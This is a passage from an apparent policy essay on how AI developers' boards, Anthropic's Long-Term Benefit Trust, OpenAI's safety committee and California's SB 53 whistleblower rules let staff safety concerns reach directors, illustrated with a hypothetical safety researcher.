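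Even when the report appears, it may not mention the committee. The company, not the nonprofit, has to write it, and the agreement doesn't require it to cover oversight. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to include the committee's decisions to delay models, its staff and budget, and what managers told it about safety incidents. The group also wants confirmation that the committee's contractual rights will remain in force after a stock market listing, which OpenAI's finance chief has told employees to expect in 2027 or sooner. A company that sells shares to the public has to explain who controls it, so a prospectus may reveal more about the committee's powers than the annual report does.

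## Anthropic's trust, its founders' votes and the boards of other companies

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a less direct role than OpenAI's committee, which can stop a model. The trust can elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, who oversee the managers who make decisions about models. It holds this power through a single special share, Class T, which carries no right to profits. The trustees have no financial stake in the company.

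Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. To do so, it had to explain its governance to investors, first in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, and then in a final prospectus. These documents answered some old questions about the trust and described a second special share, which gives the company's founders slightly more than half of the votes on most other matters.

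### The trustees and the directors

The trust has five seats. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other three trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who joined in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The fifth seat was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, after notifying the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit.

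None of the four trustees is mainly an AI researcher. Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. That seems a fair description of its membership, though a background in AI research may matter less for choosing directors than for reviewing test results.

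The fifth place became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. But the ban on financial stakes evidently doesn't stop a trustee from taking a senior post at the company, and a waiting period would remove doubt about whether the prospect of one had influenced a trustee's decisions.

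The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, worked out who had elected each director as of early October, shortly before the listing:

| Director | Position | Elected by |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | Common shareholders |
| Daniela Amodei | President; chairs the board | Common shareholders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Outside director | Preferred shareholders (investors) |
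| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix; lead independent director | The trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former White House official | The trust (inferred by elimination) |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | The trust |
| Vacant | | The trust |

Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to a Reuters article that KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* carried. So the trust appears to have chosen both members of the committee where Ines's concern would naturally go. Neither man comes from AI research, but Narasimhan's industry has to test its products before selling them, so he might follow a dispute about a biology test better than most directors.

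Management still has a strong position on this board. The president chairs it and sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq, where the shares trade, normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic counts as one because of the trust's power over the board. This exemption has made it easier for an executive to help choose directors.

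### A majority of seats

The trust gained its power gradually. Under the original plan, as Morley and colleagues described it, the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. The board later grew to seven. Kingston, a professor of business ethics who has followed the trust closely, reports that Anthropic announced on 14 April 2026 that Narasimhan's appointment had given trust-appointed directors a majority. Kingston himself answered "Kinda" to the question of whether the trust now elects a majority.

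The majority lasted a few weeks. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May, and by early October the trust had not replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. As loops points out, the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. For about five months, Dario Amodei could therefore have had the deciding vote on a board that was supposed to oversee him. No known decision depended on that vote, and the trust could have ended the arrangement at any time by filling the seat.

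The S-1 gives the trust a majority of the "authorized members" of the board, meaning all seats, filled or vacant. Zinner also notes that one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. If that approval has to come from outside the trust, the trustees can freely fill only three of the seven seats.

### What the trustees hear and what they can do

Anthropic must tell the trust in advance about certain actions. The examples loops gives are transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. Ordinary product launches are not among them. Trustees who disliked a planned action could urge the directors they elected to oppose it.

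The trustees learn about models mainly from the Risk Reports they receive under the company's scaling policy, only some of which need their approval.

Accounts of the trust's powers differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes a trust that can block important decisions. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that the S-1 expressly denies the trustees authority to manage the company day to day or set its strategy. Both can be right if "block" refers to the approval of certain Risk Reports or to pressure through the directors. These accounts do not show that trustees can veto a launch whenever they like.

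If a trustee somehow heard about Ines's forty answers, the most useful response would be to call a director. The director could question management that day, but would owe legal duties to the company and not have to follow the trustee's wishes. The trustees' own power takes longer to have an effect. For instance, they could remove directors who had gone two years without asking which version of a model the tests covered, and choose replacements who would ask. That could improve how the company handles many later concerns without helping Ines with hers.

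### The founders' share

Anthropic's seven co-founders hold the other special share, Class F, through Founder LLC. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Like the trust's share, it has no claim on profits.

Issuing more stock does not dilute the founders' 50.1%. Lichtenberg (2026) describes two limits on their voting power in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their share's votes follow the split among holders of Class A, the ordinary shares that the public can buy. The founders' share also ends once fewer than three of them have remained in the LLC for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date.

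Anthropic says the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a Reuters article that Ya Libnan reposted as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). They know the technology far better than an outside shareholder would, and the arrangement protects them from a fund that wants faster launches. But unlike the trustees, they have a financial stake in the company. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, which were worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, but the remaining $4 billion or so would still give them considerable reason to care about the share price.

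Two of the founders also run the company. The trust's directors could overrule management about a release by four votes to three, but only if all four seats were filled and all four directors were present and agreed. The founders' share cannot change that vote, since shareholders do not vote on launches, but it does ensure that the other three seats go to people the founders trust.

### Can the founders and staff overrule the trust?

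Critics have long suspected that somebody could get rid of the trust if it became inconvenient. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not published the details.

The company's charter protected the trust more than this suggested. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an older version allowed changes to the trust's rights only with a specified vote of stockholders and the support of 75% of the board, which meant four directors on a board of five. Once the trust had elected three directors, at least two of those three would have had to agree to any change.

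Besides the charter, the trust operates under a trust agreement, which was still unpublished in early October 2026. In a paper that Fortune (2026) summarised in June, Fried concluded that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. The charter that loops examined contained no such power. It allowed the trust's share to be converted into ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholders consented. loops therefore presumed that any way to dissolve the trust without its consent was in the trust agreement. If so, an outsider who read only the charter would have thought the trust safer than it was.

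After the S-1 came out, Mowshowitz wrote that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. He was referring to the company's new share structure, in which employees other than the co-founders receive Class E stock. This stock carries no economic rights, and its holders vote "only on certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as specified protections.

The S-1's summary of the share classes is consistent with Mowshowitz's reading but does not prove it. According to the summary, the founders hold a majority of the general vote and employees have a say on some protected subjects, so a change to the trust could plausibly require the approval of both. The summary does not state how large a majority would be needed among employees, or whether the board or the trust itself would also have to agree. The filing does provide for a future without the trust's share. According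 to KSL, Anthropic wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", and its directors would still have to follow its public benefit provisions.

"Overrule" may also overstate what the founders and employees could do. A vote to abolish the trust, or to take away its right to elect directors, would change who governs Anthropic, but it would not quickly reverse a single decision by the trust's directors. The threat of such a vote might still influence them.

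### What the employees' votes are worth

If Mowshowitz is right, the founders could not remove the trust without persuading Anthropic's staff, which gives the staff an unusual power. An employee who joined because of the company's safety commitments could vote to keep the trust meant to protect those commitments. At most companies, employees can vote on such a question only through any ordinary shares they own.

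Ines could not use her Class E stock to delay a particular model's launch, demand a new test of it or put a question about it to the safety and risk committee. Her colleagues could not do so with their ordinary shares either, because the founders hold a majority of the general vote.

It is also uncertain which side staff would take in a crisis. In 2023 most of OpenAI's employees signed a letter supporting their chief executive against the directors who had dismissed him. Anthropic's staff might do the same if the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei. Many would have worked with him for years, and some would own shares that might fall in value without him. Their votes would then help remove the trust just when it had used its strongest power. A formal vote would take longer to arrange than a letter, though, so the trustees would have some time to explain themselves.

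### The trust and the Mythos release

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos to the public and instead gave selected organisations access through its Project Glasswing programme. *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) describes Mythos as the first model that the company had publicly judged too risky for general release. The trust reportedly influenced this decision, which would make it the most important known case of the trust affecting a release.

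The trust could not have forced the decision through a board majority, because it did not yet have one. Nolan's article appeared on 10 April, four days before Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust had become a majority. The trustees may well have advised caution, since Kahn reports that they advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially those about the risks of AI. But nobody outside can tell how much difference any advice made without knowing what the trustees recommended and what executives had intended to do before hearing from them.

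Managers also had their own reasons to limit the release. Nolan suggested that the unusual stance could benefit Anthropic in the long run, and a company that markets itself on safety may gain customers by holding a model back. Because the decision suited both the trustees and the executives, it is a weak test of the trust. If the trust's directors stopped a release that the executives wanted, that would be much stronger evidence.

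### Choosing directors or reviewing decisions

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements meant to keep trustees from having any financial interest in the company, so that they can balance the public's interests with those of stockholders. OpenAI's Foundation, by contrast, owns a large stake in the company it controls. Anthropic's investors cannot vote out the majority of the board if they dislike its caution.

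There is also a reasonable argument for leaving individual decisions to directors, who have legal duties, regular access to managers and the authority to give orders. If five trustees with other jobs had to approve every launch, they would either delay harmless products or approve most launches without much thought. By choosing good directors, the trustees can affect every decision the board makes, including ones nobody foresaw when the founders designed the trust.

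The drawback is that a concern has to pass through one more group before it reaches the trust. Even if Ines's concern reached the directors, the trustees would still have to notice that the board had handled it badly, and they may know little about how the directors spend their time. If management gives the board only reassuring test results, the trustees could see a calm, well-run board and reappoint everyone.

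Secrecy has made the arrangement harder to judge. Four days before the S-1 appeared, Bilanz called the trust opaque and noted that its governing terms were undisclosed. loops named two unpublished documents, the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement that might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. A private company can sometimes justify keeping such contracts confidential, but Anthropic asks the public to rely on them. It could have published them years earlier without revealing anything about its models.

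In the foreword to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to issue every year, Daniela Amodei wrote that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith". The report ends with about two pages of commentary from the trust. The trustees could use those pages to say how often they had advised against a plan and what happened next, and readers would learn more about the trust from that than from its formal powers.

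### What the listing changes

Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had sold 1.127 billion ordinary shares at $83 each. The founders now have more control than before, although new shareholders usually weaken a company's founders. Until the listing, preferred shareholders elected one director and common shareholders elected two. Founder LLC now has a majority of the votes for all three seats.

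The largest outside holders have even less say. Amazon owns 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, according to the prospectus figures Zinner cites, but both hold Class N shares, which carry no vote on general matters. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, bought more of these shares alongside the listing.

Some of these companies have influence through contracts instead. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure, and about $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. The company owes this money regardless of which class of shares controls the board. If directors held back a major model for a year, the company would still have to pay for computing power while giving up much of the income meant to cover it. But Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from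 the share sales, more than enough for the first year's payments, so the listing has probably made a short delay easier to afford for now.

A long delay would conflict with what Anthropic has told investors. In Mowshowitz's reading, the S-1 presents AI that helps build better AI as the core of the business plan and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. He also concludes that the company will not slow down on its own and that it wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. Directors can still order a pause, but they would be abandoning a plan that investors had just paid tens of billions of dollars to support.

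The listing also introduces the $2 million threshold for suits over how the board balances profit and the public benefit. At the offer price, $2 million is about 24,000 shares.

When the founders' share ends, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, KSL reports. An investor would then need at least two annual elections to replace most of the directors whom shareholders elect. This would protect a careless board as well as a cautious one from impatient owners.

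### Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX

The other large American developers have no equivalent of the trust, and AI is one of many subjects that their boards oversee. At Microsoft, the board's environmental, social and public policy committee oversees the responsible AI programme. At Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, the audit and compliance committee has had general responsibility for major risks. An evaluator at Google DeepMind therefore works in one part of a company whose directors also oversee search, advertising and data centres.

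Shareholders have tried to make these duties more specific. In 2024 the investment firm Trillium proposed that Alphabet amend its audit and compliance committee's charter to cover AI expressly, but the proposal failed. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held slightly more than half of the votes, so it could not have passed without at least one of them. A 2024 proposal at Meta for a report on misinformation from generative AI also failed. Mark Zuckerberg alone has held about 61% of the votes there.

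Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so its votes are a better guide to what investors want. A similar proposal about misinformation won about 21% of the vote there in December 2023. That is a respectable result for a proposal that management opposed, but a vote on misinformation gives little indication of how investors would vote on dangerous abilities or loss of control.

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. Elon Musk is SpaceX's chief executive and controls most of its votes, so he could replace a director who tried to delay one of xAI's models against his wishes. xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation in 2024. Musk has warned about human extinction for years and may be more willing than most executives to stop a dangerous model. If he were not, SpaceX's other directors would be in a weaker position than Anthropic's, because a founder of Anthropic cannot remove four of its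 directors.

### How the bodies compare

In the table, "none known" means only that public records don't confirm any. A body may have staff or have delayed a model without anyone announcing it.

| Body | Power over releases | Source of information | Own staff | Route for workers | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can halt a release | Briefings from management; its chair attends the company's board meetings | None known | Promised engagement with representatives of safety teams | Two formal requests for delay |
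| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Indirect, through directors; must approve certain Risk Reports | Advance notice of certain actions; Risk Reports | None known | Internal feedback that accompanies Risk Reports | Elects directors; said to have influenced the Mythos release |
| Anthropic's board, with its safety and risk committee | General authority over management; must approve certain Risk Reports | Management; Risk Reports | None known | Internal feedback that accompanies Risk Reports | None known |
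| Boards of Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX | General authority over management | Mainly management | None known for AI safety | None known specifically for AI safety | None known |

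## Reporting channels that must reach directors

Since 1 January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest AI developers to let certain staff report dangers anonymously, and to share those reports with directors at least once a quarter. Directors at OpenAI and Anthropic otherwise hear about staff concerns mainly through management's briefings and reports. The law also defines catastrophic risk and lets the state penalise a company for breaking its own safety framework.

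### The channel and the quarterly report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prohibits a "frontier developer" from retaliating against covered employees for making certain reports. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Covered employees are the staff responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem.

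Under SB 53, a "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must provide a "reasonable internal process" for covered employees to report anonymously. An employee can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities present a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and what it has done in response.

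At least once a quarter, the company must share "the disclosures and responses" with its officers and directors. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* describes these as summaries, but the statute doesn't mention summaries. The difference matters because managers often weaken a concern when they reword it. A company that sent its board only a count of reports would have a weak case that it had complied.

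The duty applies only to reports that staff make through this process. If Ines tells her manager that the test report describes an old version of the model, SB 53 does not require anyone to inform the directors, but the company must share the same concern with them if she submits it through the anonymous channel. This gives her a reason to use the channel even if she doesn't mind being identified.

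If a report alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the company does not have to share it with that person, but must still share it with the other officers and directors. Read literally, this exception does not prohibit sharing, so the company could still show a chief executive a complaint about them. The statute also does not specify who prepares the quarterly papers, and that person may well work for the accused.

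The timetable is the most obvious problem for Ines. Her model ships in nine days, the first monthly update could arrive three weeks after the launch, and the directors might not see her report for almost three months. SB 53 sets only minimum requirements, so a company could forward urgent reports the same day. It also doesn't require directors to discuss what they receive, although they could face a claim under Delaware law if they ignore repeated warnings.

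It is also unclear who would notice if the company never sent the quarterly report. The state's penalty of up to $1 million covers breaches of the transparency rules, but the duty to inform directors is in a separate chapter of the law. A covered employee can ask a court for an injunction, but someone who reported anonymously cannot see what the board received. A company could strengthen the duty by writing it into its safety framework, since breaking the framework can bring that penalty.

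### Three people with the same concern

Suppose Ines's company is a large frontier developer whose framework promises to test the version it releases. Three people notice that it is about to release a version it has not tested: a product engineer who builds the chat interface, a biologist employed by an outside firm to run some of the tests, and Ines herself.

| | Safety researcher | Product engineer | Outside contractor |
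|---|---|---|---|
| Right to use the anonymous channel | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Protection for reporting a breach of SB 53 | Yes | Yes, under older state law | Probably none |
| Protection for reporting a catastrophic danger when the company has broken no law | Yes | Doubtful | Probably none |
| Directors must receive the report | Yes, if she uses the channel | Only if the company opens the channel to all staff, and perhaps not even then | No |

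Ines would do best to report a breach of the framework, because a mismatch between version numbers is easier to prove than a danger to more than 50 people. But if the framework only requires the company to finish testing before launch, the company has not broken it yet. Until launch, she may have to base her report on the danger itself, and forty answers are weak evidence of that.

The engineer's protection under SB 53 depends on how a court reads "covered employee". The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that the term could include only the safety staff who work on catastrophic risks, or a large share of a company's staff, such as anyone with some responsibility for information security. Either way, California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, which now includes breaking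 the framework. An engineer who thinks the model is dangerous even though the company has followed its rules has much less protection.

The institute also thinks that an engineer who reports a violation through the anonymous channel should be protected, because the people who run the channel have authority to investigate. But the company might not give the engineer access to it. If only a few employees can use the channel, those who do are easier to identify, and SB 53 does not expressly forbid a company from trying to find out who made a report.

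The biologist has the weakest position. Neither SB 53 nor the general law covers contractors, although companies often use them for red-teaming and evaluations. The institute thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that they are really an employee. Greenberg Traurig likewise points to California's broad definitions of "employee" and advises AI developers to check their contractors' practices. A researcher at an independent evaluation group who has access to the model for only two weeks would find it much harder to argue that they are an employee.

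### The threshold, the proof and the penalty

The institute considers SB 53's harm threshold too high. An employee has to estimate the size of a disaster that has not happened, and a danger to 40 people would not qualify. New York's general whistleblower law can cover significant harm to a single person. SB 53's threshold also excludes any cyberattack, however large, that a human directs with a model's help.

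The law uses the same threshold to decide which employees are protected and which reports go to directors. Directors' limited time may justify a high threshold for the reports they receive. But the law could have protected employees who report smaller dangers and still required the company to send only the gravest reports to the board.

A less visible gap is that an employee needs stronger grounds to be protected from retaliation than to use the channel. Ines may use it if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she is protected only if she has "reasonable cause to believe" it. If she reported the danger based on forty answers and the company identified her, a court might decide that she had used the channel properly but had no claim under this section. A careful lawyer would tell her to repeat the tests first, which would use up some of her nine days.

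The institute also criticises the fine for retaliation, which is at most $10,000 per violation. That is 0.002% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. The threat of a lawsuit is probably a better deterrent. Once an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can also order temporary relief and award legal fees. The institute and Greenberg Traurig both think an employee could win damages, which might be large for a researcher with valuable shares.

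In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Princeton researcher Luskin (2025) is less confident because the law does not spell out back pay or compensation, and concludes that the law's qualifications make it "all but unusable for whistleblowers". That seems too harsh, because most of the criticism concerns reports of catastrophic danger. Someone who reports a broken framework or a misleading public statement does not have to show that anybody could die.

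### Which companies the law covers now

According to the institute, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers on 26 January 2026, and only OpenAI was a large one. SpaceX bought xAI the following month. Because the law counts affiliates' revenue, xAI is probably now a large developer too. Google and Meta easily pass the revenue test, so whether they count as large frontier developers depends on the size of their biggest training runs.

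Anthropic's position became less clear in December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published the company's data on how well its models predict text, as part of a debate about how to limit the pace of AI development. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that, according to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, but those models still fall below that threshold. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic has clarified that its figure already includes both stages.

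Even if most of a company's models fall below the threshold, training a single model above it makes the company a frontier developer. Starting to train one is enough, even if the company never releases it. Another LessWrong commenter made a plausible guess that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceed the threshold. Anthropic supported SB 53 and publishes a safety framework, so it may well follow the rules whether or not it has to.

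If Anthropic has at least one "frontier model", meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations, its covered employees can also use the channel to report catastrophic dangers from its smaller models. SB 53's whistleblower chapter refers to "foundation models", which have no minimum size, whereas its rules on frameworks and public reports apply only to frontier models. A researcher worried about a smaller Claude model could therefore report a catastrophic danger, but might not be able to claim under SB 53 that the company had broken its framework. If Anthropic has no frontier model, its staff have no right to the channel.

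An employee may not know whether their employer has used enough computing power to count as a frontier developer. The most practical sign is the notice of rights that every frontier developer must post at work or send to covered employees each year.

The threshold may also become outdated. If companies learn to build more capable models with less computing power, the law will not cover some of the models it was meant for. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions, and it should prefer ones that outsiders can verify. According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department considered only comments received before 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan's article. The department can still take the article into account, but only the legislature can change the law.

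### What the companies promise

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers more people and more kinds of harm than SB 53. It applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company, and it defines an "AI Safety Concern" as any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. All three people in the example could use it, and so could someone worried about a chatbot that encourages distressed users. Staff can report anonymously through an "Integrity Line", and OpenAI promises that it cannot use metadata from the line to identify them.

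The policy handles misconduct and safety concerns differently. For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, assigns an investigator and normally gives an update within 30 days. OpenAI also reviews safety concerns, but the policy states that this review is not a formal investigation, and OpenAI promises only to say when it is over. An intentional breach of a safety policy counts as misconduct, so Ines might get a faster answer if she alleged that her managers knew the report was out of date, but she may have no evidence of that and may not want to accuse them.

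Reviewers of a safety concern consider whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. That suits Ines, whose complaint is that the decision-makers have the wrong test results, but it would do little for a colleague who thinks well-informed executives have made a bad choice. OpenAI's Compliance team and subject experts decide whether to pass a concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee, and may instead conclude that the company has already dealt with it properly. The policy offers no appeal.

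The quarterly report under SB 53 is therefore an important addition, because it does not depend on Compliance's judgement. It goes to the developer's directors, and at OpenAI the developer is presumably the for-profit company. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, should see it too, because he is entitled to the information those directors regularly receive.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's new policy the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy of any frontier AI company. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations about the previous version, and found that the new one at least partly addressed eight. For example, the Compliance team's central role eases the old worry that the company's lawyers controlled the channel. But the policy does not mention the monthly updates or the quarterly report to directors that SB 53 requires. If the law applies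 as expected, OpenAI must provide both anyway, but staff are more likely to learn about them from the policy than from the California Labor Code.

The December 2025 review gave OpenAI 25% for speak-up culture based on its safety framework. It did not score this policy, which promises anonymity and freedom from retaliation. Those promises would bind OpenAI more strongly if they were in the framework, because the state cannot penalise a company for breaking an ordinary staff policy.

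Anthropic's public commitments on reporting are narrower. Its 2025 scaling policy let staff report possible breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the company promised a way to take reports about that officer's conduct to a director. AIWI notes that Anthropic later published a separate policy on reporting breaches. A route to a director is valuable, but a process for reporting breaches does not clearly cover a researcher who thinks the scaling policy itself is too weak.

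Other companies had published less. In the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 survey, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI linked to its policy, while at least two of the other four companies listed said theirs was not public. AIWI found in January 2026 that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had still not published one. Its founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company, which he would not name, had responded to AIWI's campaign for publication with a cease-and-desist letter. Job applicants, contractors and outside experts cannot check whether an unpublished policy is good.

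### The older rule for accounting complaints

American law has required a channel between staff and directors since 2002, though only for accounting. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that year, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 301 requires the audit committee of a listed company to set up procedures for handling complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing, and to let employees submit concerns about questionable accounting or auditing confidentially and anonymously. The committee consists of independent directors, who can hire their own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense.

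The accounting rule makes directors responsible for the channel itself, whereas SB 53 lets management run it and tell the board afterwards. An audit committee could require any complaint about the finance chief to go straight to the committee's chair. But the accounting rule does not guarantee that directors will read every complaint, and committees can leave the sorting to company staff or an outside hotline firm. SB 53 is stricter in that respect, and it also gives complainants a right to updates.

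Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have long had to follow the accounting rule. Anthropic must now follow it too, because its exemption as a controlled company does not cover audit committees. The rule would not help Ines, since an outdated biology test is not an accounting problem. Still, these companies already have an anonymous complaint procedure overseen by a board committee, and they could extend it to safety without waiting for a new law.

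Whistleblower protection under Sarbanes-Oxley also depended heavily on who counted as an employee. The Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 retaliation cases, many of them because the person worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). Congress closed that gap in 2010, and the Supreme Court later held that Sarbanes-Oxley also protects employees of a listed company's contractors. If California's courts read "covered employee" narrowly, SB 53 could go through a similar period of dismissed claims.

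A later federal law, the Dodd-Frank Act, gives employees a reason to report outside the company. AIWI points out that the act's protection against retaliation does not cover people who report only internally and never to the SEC. An employee who goes only to the audit committee, as most boards would prefer, therefore lacks that protection, though Sarbanes-Oxley may still apply.

### Europe, other states and Congress

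European law protects a wider group than SB 53. The EU's whistleblower directive covers contractors, former employees, job applicants and shareholders, as OpenAI acknowledges in the European appendix to its policy. The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the authorities took no appropriate action in time or there is an imminent danger to the public. The AI Act extends the directive to reports of breaches of the Act, starting on 2 August 2026 under the original timetable. Staff can also report to the EU through a secure online tool, which opened in November 2025, according to Transformer.

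The outside biologist would therefore be much better off in Dublin than in San Francisco if the company's conduct might breach EU law. But the directive has no equivalent of the quarterly report. It requires a company to follow up on a report and reply to the person who made it, but doesn't require it to inform the board.

New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the Illinois law, like California's, requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights and give them an anonymous internal reporting process. Its comparison lists no such process for New York's frontier law, though the state's general whistleblower law already protects reports of danger.

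Neither of the main federal proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and it was still a bill when Gitau and colleagues analysed it in July 2026. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" from AI, without setting a minimum number of deaths. Those who won a retaliation claim could receive double back pay, and companies could not use arbitration clauses or non-disclosure agreements to stop protected reports.

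Gitau and colleagues support the bill but worry about its protection for reports of a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger. They fear that this wording could let an employer defend itself by pointing to any response, even a superficial one. They also note that the bill leaves out staff of independent evaluation groups and does not cover breaches of state law. It would therefore not protect someone who reported only that a company had broken SB 53. The bill aims to prevent retaliation rather than to inform boards, so it could fully protect a report that directors never hear about.

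The Great American AI Act could weaken California's existing rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft in June 2026. It would ban retaliation against employees who report violations of federal AI law, but it leaves out the notice of rights and the anonymous internal process that California requires. It would also stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this clause to affect laws such as SB 53 most.

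California could argue that a rule about how employers treat their staff does not regulate model development. SB 53 is severable, so a court can strike down one part and keep the rest, and the anonymous channel and the quarterly report might survive. But they would be less useful if the duty to follow a published framework disappeared, because Ines could no longer report a breach of the framework under state law and would have to show a catastrophic danger instead.

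### Whether hotlines work

The best-known evidence on internal hotlines is a 2020 study by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, who analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. AIWI's *AI Companies* quotes their main finding, that more reports were associated with fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits.

The study suggests that directors should worry at least as much about a hotline that nobody uses as about one that receives many complaints, even though many complaints could mean that a company has many problems. If an AI company's quarterly reports contained no disclosures for two years, its directors should ask whether staff knew about the channel and trusted it.

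The study does not prove that the reports caused the better results. Well-run companies may both earn their employees' trust and break fewer laws. If so, a new hotline at a badly run company would achieve less. Fines and lawsuits are also a poor measure of catastrophic risk, because a company could avoid both for years while a serious danger developed. Nor could the researchers observe accidents that reports had prevented.

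A survey of more than 1,200 companies by EQS, which sells whistleblowing software, gives weaker support. Among companies that had lost money through misconduct, a third said they had uncovered more than 80% of the damage through their reporting channels. EQS has an interest in that result, and the figure leaves out losses the companies never discovered.

A hotline without protection can also expose the people who use it to retaliation. AIWI cites research by the whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn and colleagues, who found that people who reported internally account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That share would be high even if reporting outside were just as dangerous, because most whistleblowers report inside the company first. The SEC found in 2021 that about three-quarters of the people who received its whistleblower awards had done so.

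None of this evidence comes from AI companies, and none of the six that AIWI rated publishes how many reports it receives or what happens to them. By comparison, 54% of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study released statistics about whistleblowing cases. From 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an anonymised annual report on the disclosures that covered employees make to the state. It will not include reports made only inside the companies, which are the ones that go to directors under SB 53.

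## Proposals for connecting staff concerns to the board

Directors learn of a problem through a hotline only if an employee decides to use it. Researchers have proposed other routes, some of which would let directors find a problem before anyone complains.

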